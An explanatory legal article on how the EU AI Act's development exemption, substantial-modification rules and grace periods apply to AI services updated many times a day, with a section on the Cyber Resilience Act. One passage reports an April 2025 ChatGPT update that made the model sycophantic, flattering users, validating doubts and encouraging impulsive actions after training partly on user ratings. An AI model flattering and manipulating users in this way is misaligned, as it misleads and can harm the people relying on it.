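# Research, development and EU product law: can an AI system that is always being developed stay outside the rules?

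## How EU product law decides what it covers

European Union product law sets the requirements that toys, lifts, machines, medical devices and many other goods must meet before a company may sell them in the EU. These requirements apply when a company first offers a finished product to someone else on the EU market, and they mostly do not cover the work it does before then. In 2024 the EU took the same approach to artificial intelligence. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies when a company supplies an AI system or model, or in some cases when it starts to use a system itself, and exempts research, testing and development up to that point.

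The design assumes that development stops and supply starts at an identifiable moment. Much AI has no such moment. Companies change an online service many times a day while customers are using it, and some run their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Whether they can rely on the exemption depends on a few definitions, most of which the AI Act took from older legislation on physical goods.

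### Requirements before supply, surveillance after it

The older legislation grew out of a trade problem. According to the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), until the mid-1980s officials wrote the technical details of each product into the law, and every member state had to agree, so progress was slow. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had held in the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979 that goods lawfully sold in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A country could keep them out only for a legitimate public reason, and only as far as that reason required. In 1985 the member states' ministers responded with what they called the New Approach, which still shapes EU product law.

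Under the New Approach, legislation states only "essential requirements", the results that a product must achieve. The Machinery Directive, for example, requires that a software fault in a machine's control system not create a hazard. European standards bodies draw up harmonised standards that describe how to achieve these results. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standards, but if they do, their products are presumed to conform. Otherwise, they must prove conformity by other means.

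Manufacturers prove compliance before supply, in a procedure called conformity assessment. For simple products, the manufacturer checks its own production. Where the risks are more severe or the technology more complex, the legislation can require an outside body to examine the design or the company's quality system. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. After supply, national market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can have dangerous ones recalled. The New Legislative Framework, a package of 2008, made this system a template for later product legislation and gave enforcement after supply as much weight as the requirements before it. In June 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described a forthcoming Commission initiative, the "European product act", that would revise the framework together with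 the rules on standards and market surveillance.

EU product law applies when a product is supplied because the law has two aims that depend on supply. One is free movement of goods, and a machine that never leaves the factory crosses no border, so national rules cannot obstruct it. The other is to protect users, who are exposed to a product's hazards only once somebody supplies it to them. According to the European Commission's guide, a factory in the EU may therefore build goods that fail EU requirements, provided that it exports them and none end up on the EU market. Other law protects people inside the factory by requiring employers to make sure that work equipment is safe. Article 1 of the AI Act sets out the same two aims, a working internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

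Much of the detail on what counts as supply comes from the Blue Guide, which is not law. The European Commission writes in the guide's opening notice that only the legislation has legal force, that only the Court of Justice can interpret it bindingly, and that the Commission might argue something different in court. The Commission attaches a similar disclaimer to its online explanation of placing on the market for energy-using products. National authorities still rely heavily on the guide, two law firms reported when the current edition came out, in Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) and White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*. Another firm's article, Noerr's *Blue Guide*, objects that the Commission takes on the legislature's job when it uses guidance to settle what placing on the market means for online trade. The guide also needs care when applied to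 AI, because it dates from 2022, two years before the AI Act, and was written with lifts and radios in mind. The Commission expects the guide's definitions to matter for other legislation that uses the same concepts, which the AI Act does, but applying them to a language model is reasoning by analogy.

### The three triggers

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the events that make the Act apply. The wording below follows *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text that the law firm Osborne Clarke prepared after the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

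- **Making available on the market** is the supply, as part of a commercial activity, of an AI system or general-purpose AI model for distribution or use in the EU. It makes no difference whether anyone pays.
- **Placing on the market** is the first time that a company makes the system or model available in the EU.
- **Putting into service** is "the supply of an AI system for first use", either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the EU, and in both cases for the system's intended purpose.

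The provider is whoever develops the system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal use.

The sale of a hydraulic press illustrates how the first two work in ordinary product law. When an Italian company builds a press and sells it to a distributor in Poland, it places the press on the market. When the distributor sells it to a workshop in Gdańsk, it makes the press available a second time. A lease, loan or gift would also count, and under the European Commission's guide, so would an advertisement if the press already exists. Each press has its own date of placing on the market, so if the Italian company ships an identical press two years later, after the requirements have changed, the later press must meet the new ones.

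In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission gives the example of a CV-screening tool. The tool's developer is a provider, and a bank that uses it to sift job applications is a deployer. When the developer first licenses the tool to an EU bank, it places the tool on the market and also puts it into service, because it has supplied the tool directly to a deployer for first use. If the developer instead licenses the tool to nobody and uses it to sift applications for its own jobs in the EU, it still puts the tool into service, because own use is enough.

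### Prototypes and own use

A prototype in the factory is outside most product law. The legislation covers finished products, and in the European Commission's reading, a company makes a product available only when it offers or agrees to transfer it "after the stage of manufacture has taken place". An unfinished press that only the manufacturer's engineers handle on a test bench meets neither condition. The Commission likewise says that AI research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the AI Act.

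Under the default rule in the Blue Guide, a company does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the particular law covers own use. EDANA, a trade association for the nonwovens industry, reproduces this rule in *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation*. Machinery law does cover own use, so a company that builds a press for its own production line has to meet the requirements as if it had sold the press. Covering own use makes sense on safety grounds, since a worker faces the same hazard at a home-built press as at a bought one. EU product law therefore applied to some products that their makers never supplied to anyone well before the AI Act existed.

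The AI Act follows the machinery model for AI systems, with two limits. Own use must take place in the EU and be for the system's "intended purpose". The second limit separates a prototype under test from a tool used for work. It is awkward to apply inside a company, because the Act defines the intended purpose by reference to instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation, and a tool built for the company's own staff may have none of these.

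The Blue Guide is not consistent on this either. Cooley noticed that an example added in 2022 treats a manufacturer as placing a product on the market when it supplies the product to its own employees for their use. That is hard to reconcile with the guide's rule on own use, which it retains. The inconsistency matters because own use does not trigger the AI Act for one of the two things the Act regulates.

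### Systems and models

Those two things are AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. For example, a chatbot is an AI system, and the language model it runs on is a general-purpose AI model.

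The Act's duties depend on use for systems and on capability for models. It bans a few uses of systems and classes others, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as "high-risk", which brings requirements for conformity assessment, risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most systems fall into neither group and, according to the European Commission, carry no additional obligations. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belongs to this group.

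The triggers for AI systems and general-purpose models also differ. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it names only placing on the market. Article 1 lists rules for placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, and separately lists rules for placing models on the market. The definition of a provider makes the same distinction, and the definition of putting into service mentions only systems. The distinction looks deliberate because all four provisions are consistent with it.

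So the developer that uses its own CV-screening tool has triggered the Act, but under the articles alone, a company that uses its own general-purpose model has not triggered the rules for that model. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, however, treats some models as placed on the market when their provider builds them into its own systems. The software through which employees use the model may also be an AI system that the company has put into service, but that would trigger only the rules for systems, not the duties to evaluate the model or reduce systemic risk.

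### Two exemptions

Article 2 contains two exclusions for research, and they work differently. Article 2(6), the scientific research exemption, excludes AI systems and models, including their output, if they are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research ...". This exemption depends on what the system is for, so it continues after the system is put into service but would end if the system were given a second purpose. For example, if a university laboratory builds a tool to predict how proteins fold and uses it only for research, the tool is still outside the Act after ten years of use.

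Article 2(8), the development exemption, depends on when an activity takes place, whatever its purpose. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company developing a credit-scoring tool for profit has the same exemption as the university, and loses it on the day it supplies the tool.

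The rest of Article 2(8) limits what is exempt during development. Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies, and testing in real-world conditions, outside the laboratory, is not exempt. The European Commission summarises the Act's separate rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems. The company must submit a plan to a market surveillance authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. A test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. The people involved must give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the results. The EU legislature was evidently willing to regulate development when it affects people outside the company.

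Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer website reproduces in full, gives the reasons for both exemptions: the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding on their own. Recital 25 confirms that the development exemption covers commercial, "product-oriented" research, but adds that a company must still comply once it supplies the system that came out of the research. It also limits the scientific research exemption to systems built solely for science, so other AI systems that scientists use in their work remain subject to the Act.

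The wording of Article 2(8) creates two problems. First, the word "their" ties the exempt period to a particular system or model, but the article gives no test for deciding whether version five of a service is the same system as version four or a new one that its provider has yet to supply. The Act's concept of "substantial modification" bears on this question, but it is defined by reference to the conformity assessment that only high-risk systems undergo. Second, both exemptions refer to models being "put into service", but the Act defines that term only for systems. Read literally, a model's development period ends only when its provider places it on the market, so a model that stays inside the company would be in development for as long as it exists.

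### The timetable, and what changed in 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved several of the later dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope, exemptions, definitions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
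| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the Commission's power to enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |

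The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the Annex III uses. The legislature postponed them because the harmonised standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were behind schedule. For machinery that contains AI, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A company's use of its own AI can trigger the duties on systems but does not by itself trigger the duties on models. The duties on models are enforceable today, but the postponement has put the heaviest duties on systems a year or more away.

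Under the amendment, high-risk duties will not apply to a system supplied before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recital explains that the supply date of the first unit of the same type and model is the one that counts. For the hydraulic press, by contrast, every unit has its own date. The first-unit rule suits software better, because it is hard to say what a "unit" of an online service is, but it also gives companies a reason to describe each redesign as minor.

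The amending regulation leaves both exemptions and the definitions of the three triggers unchanged. In Article 2, it replaces paragraphs 2 and 7 and adds a paragraph 13, none of which concerns research or development, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows paragraphs 6 and 8 as they were. The new bans also apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and according to a recital they should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities. This continuity is only limited evidence that lawmakers approved of the existing approach, because the regulation was a simplification measure with a deadline and its recitals do not discuss whether supply is still the right trigger for AI.

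Current law therefore does not settle whether a company that has already supplied a system can still treat further work on it as development, or whether the Act covers a system or model that a company never supplies to anyone. Both questions will have to be worked out in actual cases.

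## A service updated many times a day

Online software gives a company its best argument for staying inside the development exemption permanently. A press maker finishes a design and ships it, but a company that runs software on its own servers can replace the program while customers are using it. Suppose a company sells employers in the EU a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for a recruiter, a use the AI Act lists as high-risk. The company releases a new version 20 times a day.

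### The argument that development never ends

The company could argue that EU product law covers finished products and that its tool has no finished version. Each release is live for 72 minutes on average, and the company designs many of them to learn something it needs for the next. It could add that Article 2(8) also exempts commercial development and is not limited to the early stages of a project.

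Much of this work needs live users. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) describes two common methods. In an A/B test, the provider randomly sends some users to a new version and compares the results with those of the current one. In a private preview, selected customers try a version before its release. Both methods produce feedback that static benchmarks cannot. On the company's argument, an employer who uses version 5,000 is taking part in a test of it.

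The company can also argue that if every release were a new product, it would need 7,300 conformity assessments a year, and would have to stop improving the tool or leave the EU. On this argument, a law meant to support innovation can hardly require that, so the whole series of versions must be development.

### First supply ends the exemption

The company is right, and Schnurr agrees, that frequent updating is intrinsic to building and maintaining AI systems. But the exemption covers only activity "prior to" placing a system on the market or putting it into service, so a system that has already been supplied isn't exempt just because work on it continues.

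The tool is on the market and in service once the first EU employer has a login and starts to screen applicants, because the definition of placing on the market does not mention completeness, stability or version numbers. Labelling the tool a "beta" or "research preview" makes no difference. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, has a rule for labelled test versions, but the AI Act's definitions contain nothing similar.

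The legislature plainly expected systems to be on the market and changing at the same time. Several other provisions would have no purpose if continuing change kept a system in development. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment. Article 43(4) has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning once on the market. Providers must also monitor their high-risk systems after supply to notice when something needs correcting.

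The company would gain very little from the more careful argument that each release is a separate system. Since the exempt period applies to a particular system, the company might concede that version 4,999 is on the market but maintain that version 5,000 is still in development. If version 5,000 is the same system as its predecessor, the exemption ended when that system was first supplied. If it is a new system, the company first supplies it on release and needs to have assessed it by then. Either way, the exemption covers, at most, the work on a version before it reaches a customer, such as trials on archived applications.

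The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines this as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and verify conformity. Such testing does not count as supply if the provider follows the rules for regulatory sandboxes, which are trials under an authority's supervision, or the Article 60 rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems.

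Schnurr considers the boundary less clear. He thinks an A/B test inside an existing service could be either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system, and he warns that a strict reading would burden providers heavily while a loose one would undermine the Act. For a high-risk tool already on the market, however, the answer depends mostly on how much the new version changes the tool. If the change is minor, the existing conformity assessment still covers the tool and the company needs no exemption. If the change is substantial, the company must either reassess the tool first or use the Article 60 procedure. That procedure suits occasional trials better than continuous release, since the company would ship 600 versions in the 30 days an authority has to reply to a testing plan. Schnurr's doubts matter more for general-purpose models and for systems that are not high-risk,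 because Article 60 does not cover them.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Being on the market does not oblige the company to reassess the tool 7,300 times a year. From 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties start to apply to recruitment tools, a provider will need a conformity assessment before it first supplies such a tool and a new one after each substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after supply that meets two conditions:

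- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, and
- the change either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The requirements include data governance, accuracy and robustness. A release that makes a page load faster affects none of them, while one that changes how often the tool ranks women below men affects several. The word "affected" is broad, since even a release that makes the tool more accurate affects how it meets the accuracy requirement. Schnurr proposes narrower criteria for official guidance, covering new functions that create or increase risks and significant changes in performance or in qualities such as bias and robustness.

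Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current customer is the only user. For recruitment tools, and for every other high-risk use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider therefore also decides alone whether a release counts as a substantial modification.

Under the same paragraph, if a high-risk system continues to learn after supply, changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. If the tool retrains itself every night on recruiters' decisions, for example, the company can assess that process once, with limits on how far the results may move, and need not assess each night's outcome. Releases that engineers write by hand do not fit the words "continue to learn", but the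 first condition in Article 3(23) has much the same effect if the company planned them.

Providers benefit from a broad plan under both rules, and Schnurr describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for them. There must be some limit to that breadth. A company that writes only that it will "improve ranking quality" has determined nothing in advance. It could instead commit to something an authority can check, such as monthly retraining on the same kind of data, with a maximum shift in selection rates between groups. In Schnurr's view, changes have to stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

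The concept comes from guidance on ordinary products. The European Commission's Blue Guide has a three-part test for when a modified product becomes a new one and a parallel test for software, both set out in Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide*. The first condition for software, according to CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, is that an update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not anticipate. The second is that the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The third is that somebody makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers it, puts it into service. Other updates generally count as maintenance. Schnurr notes that after a substantial modification, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

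The AI Act is stricter than the guide in two ways. The guide requires all three conditions to hold, so a change of purpose that adds no risk does not create a new product, whereas an unplanned change of purpose is enough on its own under Article 3(23). The guide also requires the product to be supplied again, and a software company might argue that updating an existing customer's service does not count. That argument fails under Article 43(4), which applies even if the current deployer continues to use the system.

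Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission was still preparing them in June 2026, when Schnurr suggested that they include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical device software.

### Sorting the releases

Schnurr gives the example of a similar tool, which a retailer buys to rank candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The table applies the definitions to changes like those he describes. In each case, the tool is already on the market and has been through its first assessment.

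| Change | Substantial modification? | Who must reassess |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixes a display fault | No | Nobody |
| The company retrains the tool on the past year's applications, as planned | No, if results stay within the documented limits | Nobody |
| The same retraining shifts selection rates between groups beyond those limits | Probably | The company |
| The company replaces the underlying language model, without having planned to, and accuracy changes markedly | Probably | The company |
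| The retailer changes the scoring weights in the company's settings menu | Not if the initial assessment covered those settings | Nobody, or else the retailer |
| The retailer adds attendance records and video analysis, and uses the tool for promotions | Very likely | The retailer |

In the last case, the retailer has given the tool a second high-risk purpose, new kinds of data and a new function. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original company must then help by providing information and technical access. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the company about the changes, so the company may not know that it has to help.

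Some changes are hard to classify. The retailer could start using the tool for every job it advertises, including senior ones, without anyone altering the code, the data or the general purpose of ranking applicants. But the company assessed the tool against a profile for entry-level work, and it may perform differently on applications for a finance director. Schnurr considers such an expansion within one listed use ambiguous and asks for guidance on it.

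### Small changes that add up

On most days, none of the 20 releases would be substantial. The harder problem is that small changes may add up to a different system. Suppose one release in a hundred lowers the share of applicants over 50 who reach the shortlist by 0.1 percentage points, and no release raises it. The company's tests might not detect any of these changes, but over a year 73 such releases would lower the share by 7.3 percentage points.

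Article 3(23) supports two readings. The singular "a change" suggests that the company may judge each release separately. But the definition uses the initial conformity assessment as the reference point, which suggests that the company should compare release 3,000 with the tool it originally assessed. The second reading is more convincing, because under the first a company could divide any modification into pieces too small to count. But the definition does not require the company to make that comparison at any particular time.

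The company must still meet the requirements when the tool changes gradually. If the tool becomes too inaccurate or biased to meet them, it is in breach even if no single release was substantial, and monitoring after supply should reveal the problem. But the company avoids the formal reassessment that would make it look at the whole system again.

Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. The check would be a safeguard alongside a fairly permissive rule that leaves routine updates outside the regime, and he says its benefit must be weighed against the extra compliance work. A company that already measures its tool's performance continuously could probably do the check with little additional effort. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared,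 though he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

A periodic check on one system would still miss some effects on others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software from several vendors. One vendor's program estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another vendor's program uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm program may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because its vendor validated it on the old scores.

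The clearest public example of small changes combining badly is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, since launching it there in May 2024. Each combined many minor adjustments that the company had tested independently. OpenAI rolled out another update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began fully restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

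OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes had jointly weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it decided to go ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, but it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

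ChatGPT was plainly on the market throughout, since 500 million people are too many to count as a test group. But the rules on substantial modification would not have applied even if the high-risk duties had been in force. A general-purpose chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system, so it has no initial conformity assessment to compare an update against. The Commission treats updates to an underlying model as part of that model's lifecycle, under separate rules.

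The episode also shows a weakness in the definition of substantial modification where it does apply. A provider can recognise such a modification only if it is measuring the quality that has changed. If the recruitment company had seen the same evidence before a release, with good test results, satisfied users and a few uneasy experts, it could have concluded in good faith that the release did not affect compliance.

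### Systems supplied before the start date

The incentive to call a change minor is stronger for systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties begin. Article 111(2) exempts older systems from those duties until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". If the company first supplies its tool in November 2027, just before the start date, and never changes the design significantly, it can keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without a conformity assessment. A competitor that launches an identical tool a month later needs an assessment first. The bans on certain uses of AI apply to both companies.

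General-purpose models do not have this advantage. Providers that placed models on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not they change them. Systems for public authorities also have a fixed deadline, so only high-risk systems sold to private customers have a postponement with no end date.

The grace period's wording does not suit software that changes every 72 minutes. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, the period lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged". If that meant any change at all, the recruitment tool might lose its protection on the first morning. But under the same recital, a "significant" change is what triggers full compliance, and the article uses that word too. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is of limited help, because a substantial modification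 is a departure from the initial conformity assessment, and a tool in the grace period has usually never had such an assessment. The company would have to reconstruct the design as it was on 2 December 2027 and compare later versions with it.

Admitting to a significant change is also expensive. A provider already inside the regime owes one new assessment and can probably reuse its results for the parts it left alone. A provider in the grace period takes on every high-risk duty for the first time. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing an AI system or model into compliance with the Act. A provider facing that bill has a reason to classify each of its 7,300 yearly releases as minor, since a single significant one would end the grace period. It also has a reason to release a redesign gradually, since a change that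 would obviously be significant in one release could reach customers as 100 small ones in five days.

The rule may discourage improvements. If the company discovers that its tool undervalues applicants with career breaks, it may need to redesign the ranking method to fix the problem properly, which could make the full set of rules apply. Adjusting a few weights would be cheaper and easier to describe as maintenance, but it might not fix the cause. An authority that suspected a significant change would have trouble proving it, because the grace period exempts the company from keeping detailed technical documentation.

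### Other ways to avoid the rules

The transitional rule is one of many parts of the Act that a company can follow to the letter while defeating the Act's purpose. Yew and colleagues call such conduct "avoision", meaning that it falls on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a strategy in their taxonomy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. They sort the strategies into three tiers, according to whether a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope, fit within an exemption or qualify for a less demanding category.

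The first tier includes adding a "veneer" of people or conventional software to an AI system. The recruitment company could describe its rankings as advice that a recruiter is free to ignore, and argue that the tool has no real autonomy. Or it could use AI to label applications in advance and let employers run an ordinary keyword search on the labels. It could also send the rankings to staff outside the EU who decide on the shortlist, and claim that employers in the EU receive a human decision, not an AI output. The advice argument is the weakest, because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that generate recommendations. The other two are more plausible, although under recital 22 the Act should reach foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU.

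In the second tier, Yew and colleagues discuss the exemptions for scientific research and open-source software. They repeat an earlier warning that a provider might present a high-risk system as an "in-the-wild" experiment. Such a claim resembles the argument that a system is always in development, but it relies on Article 2(6), which requires scientific research to be the system's sole purpose. A tool that the company sells to employers cannot meet that condition.

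The third tier is directly relevant to substantial modification. A customer that wants to keep a deployer's lighter duties can limit itself to changes that look small. Yew and colleagues give the example of steering a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The effect on applicants might be the same, but the customer could say that it had not changed the model. Providers have the opposite incentive. If they define the intended purpose narrowly, a customer's use is more likely to count as a change of purpose, which turns the customer into the provider. Article 3(23) offers some protection against the customer's tactic, because its test depends on how a change affects compliance and purpose, not on which technique produced it.

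These strategies are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote, and they support their case with analogies from other fields, such as a Chrysler car that counted as a light truck under US environmental rules. They also accept that courts may reject some strategies and that some loopholes lead to useful innovation.

Their remedies differ by tier. They propose that the legislature, or perhaps technical standards, clarify that systems with human or software veneers remain in scope. Standards could also set conditions that keep the exemptions close to their original purpose. For the categories, they suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third-party risk assessments, since companies currently assess themselves. For recruitment tools this would not need a new law, because Article 43(6) already allows the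 Commission to extend assessment by outside bodies to the remaining uses in Annex III. Since an outside body could not examine 20 releases a day, it could instead review the company's plan for future changes and check at intervals whether the tool still matched it.

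## Test versions under the Cyber Resilience Act

Calling the recruitment tool a "beta" does not help its provider under the AI Act, but another EU product law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does allow for test versions. The Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It covers phone apps, operating systems, laptops and smart door locks, but not medical devices, cars or software made exclusively for defence. Manufacturers must build these products securely, assess them before supplying them, attach the CE marking and deal with vulnerabilities found later.

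Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but one already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to an independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

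The Cyber Resilience Act defines "placing on the market" and "making available" in nearly the same words as the AI Act. But it has no equivalent of the AI Act's "putting into service", and a manufacturer's own use of a product does not bring it under the Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give the example of development tools that a manufacturer writes for itself, which stay outside the Act unless the manufacturer also markets them as separate products.

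### The clause on unfinished software

Under Article 6, manufacturers may supply only products that meet the security requirements. Article 4(3) makes an exception for "unfinished software". The Act does not define the term, but recital 37 gives alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples. Member states may not stop a manufacturer from supplying such software, even if it fails the requirements, provided that the manufacturer supplies it "only for a limited period required for testing purposes". The software must also carry a visible sign stating clearly that it does not comply with the Act and will not be available for anything except testing.

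Under Article 4(4), the exception does not apply to safety components covered by other EU product law. For example, software that stops a hydraulic press when a worker's hand gets too close probably cannot be released as a non-compliant beta.

Under Recital 37, the manufacturer should also assess the risks before releasing a test version, and should meet the security requirements and handle vulnerabilities as far as possible. It should not force users to upgrade to a version released only for testing. A recital does not bind manufacturers as an article does, but an authority would probably consider these expectations when judging whether a "test" was genuine.

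Unlike the AI Act's development exemption, which takes an activity outside the law altogether, this clause leaves unfinished software within the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 4(3) refers to the "making available on the market of unfinished software", so a beta in users' hands is on the market, and its non-compliance is allowed only temporarily. Article 4(2) repeats an older type of rule that lets exhibitors show non-compliant prototypes at trade fairs if a sign states that they do not comply. Exhibitors may not put these prototypes on the market until they comply. For software, the legislature went further and allowed supply, presumably because a manufacturer cannot learn much about a program from a demonstration at a stand.

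The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, released in March 2026, makes this slightly less clear. According to the draft, unfinished code that a developer shares during design and development, for instance for testing or review, is not placed on the market. If that included public betas, Article 4(3) would have almost no effect. The passage comes from a discussion of source code, so it more likely concerns developers who pass code to colleagues and reviewers than a company that offers a beta app to the public.

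### Updates and older versions

Once a finished version is on sale, the manufacturer has to know which updates require a new assessment. As under the AI Act, this depends on whether the update is a substantial modification, but the Cyber Resilience Act is concerned with compliance with its own security requirements.

Recital 39 applies the definition to software. An update is substantial if it changes the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, changes the nature of the hazard, or raises the cybersecurity risk. New icons or an extra language generally do not make an update substantial, but a new input field may, because attackers can type in malicious input that the manufacturer has to guard against.

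Security fixes usually do not count as substantial modifications, even when they alter how a function works, as long as they are meant only to reduce risk and do not change the product's purpose. This is sensible, since manufacturers would have a reason to delay patches if each one required a new assessment. The rule does not cover a new feature bundled with a security fix, because under the same recital it makes no difference whether a feature arrives separately or with a fix.

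The Commission's non-binding final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, describes a case in which even a security fix counts as a substantial modification. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this may happen when the fix creates risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for example by materially altering data flows or opening a new external interface. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had raised concerns about the draft, welcomed the final text and thought the revisions made routine fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work.

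The consequences for older products are less settled. In its FAQs, the European Commission gives the example of a smart TV that reaches the market in mid-2027, before the main duties start. In 2028 the manufacturer fixes a bug that makes apps crash, which changes nothing legally. In 2029 it releases an update that lets the TV control other devices in the home. The Commission concludes that this update is a substantial modification and that the manufacturer must now bring the TV into compliance. But *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the final guidance by the law firm Orrick, reports that a substantial modification to a product from before the start date does not oblige anyone to bring the entire product into compliance.

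All of these tests concern security. An update that lets an AI assistant open web pages and run commands on a user's laptop is probably substantial, because it gives attackers new ways in. If the recruitment company sold its tool as a desktop program and an update made it rank women lower, the update would not breach the Cyber Resilience Act as long as the program was as secure as before.

Manufacturers also have duties for versions they have replaced. They must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. This could be a very heavy burden for a company with hundreds of versions in circulation, so recital 40 allows it to provide fixes only for the latest version it has placed on the market, if users of earlier versions can move to that one free of charge and without paying for new hardware or other changes to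 their systems. If an old smartphone cannot run the newest operating system, for example, the manufacturer has to keep fixing the latest version that the phone can run. Manufacturers may keep unsupported older versions in a public archive if they warn users about the risks of using them.

### Is every download a new product?

These rules depend on when a product reaches the market. Each hydraulic press has its own date, but with a program it is not obvious which unit the date should apply to, because the manufacturer writes the program once and users make the copies.

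In October 2025, developers on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list on open-source software and regulation argued about whether each download of a program counts as a new placing on the market. One of them, Steffen Zimmermann, wrote that either version 1.0 is the product and each download only makes it available again, or each download is a product and is newly placed on the market. He thought that an FAQ on the subject somehow supported both options. Dw, in *Placing software on the market*, replied with passages from the Blue Guide and leaned towards the second. On this view, the years of support for a given version should start on the day of its last transaction.

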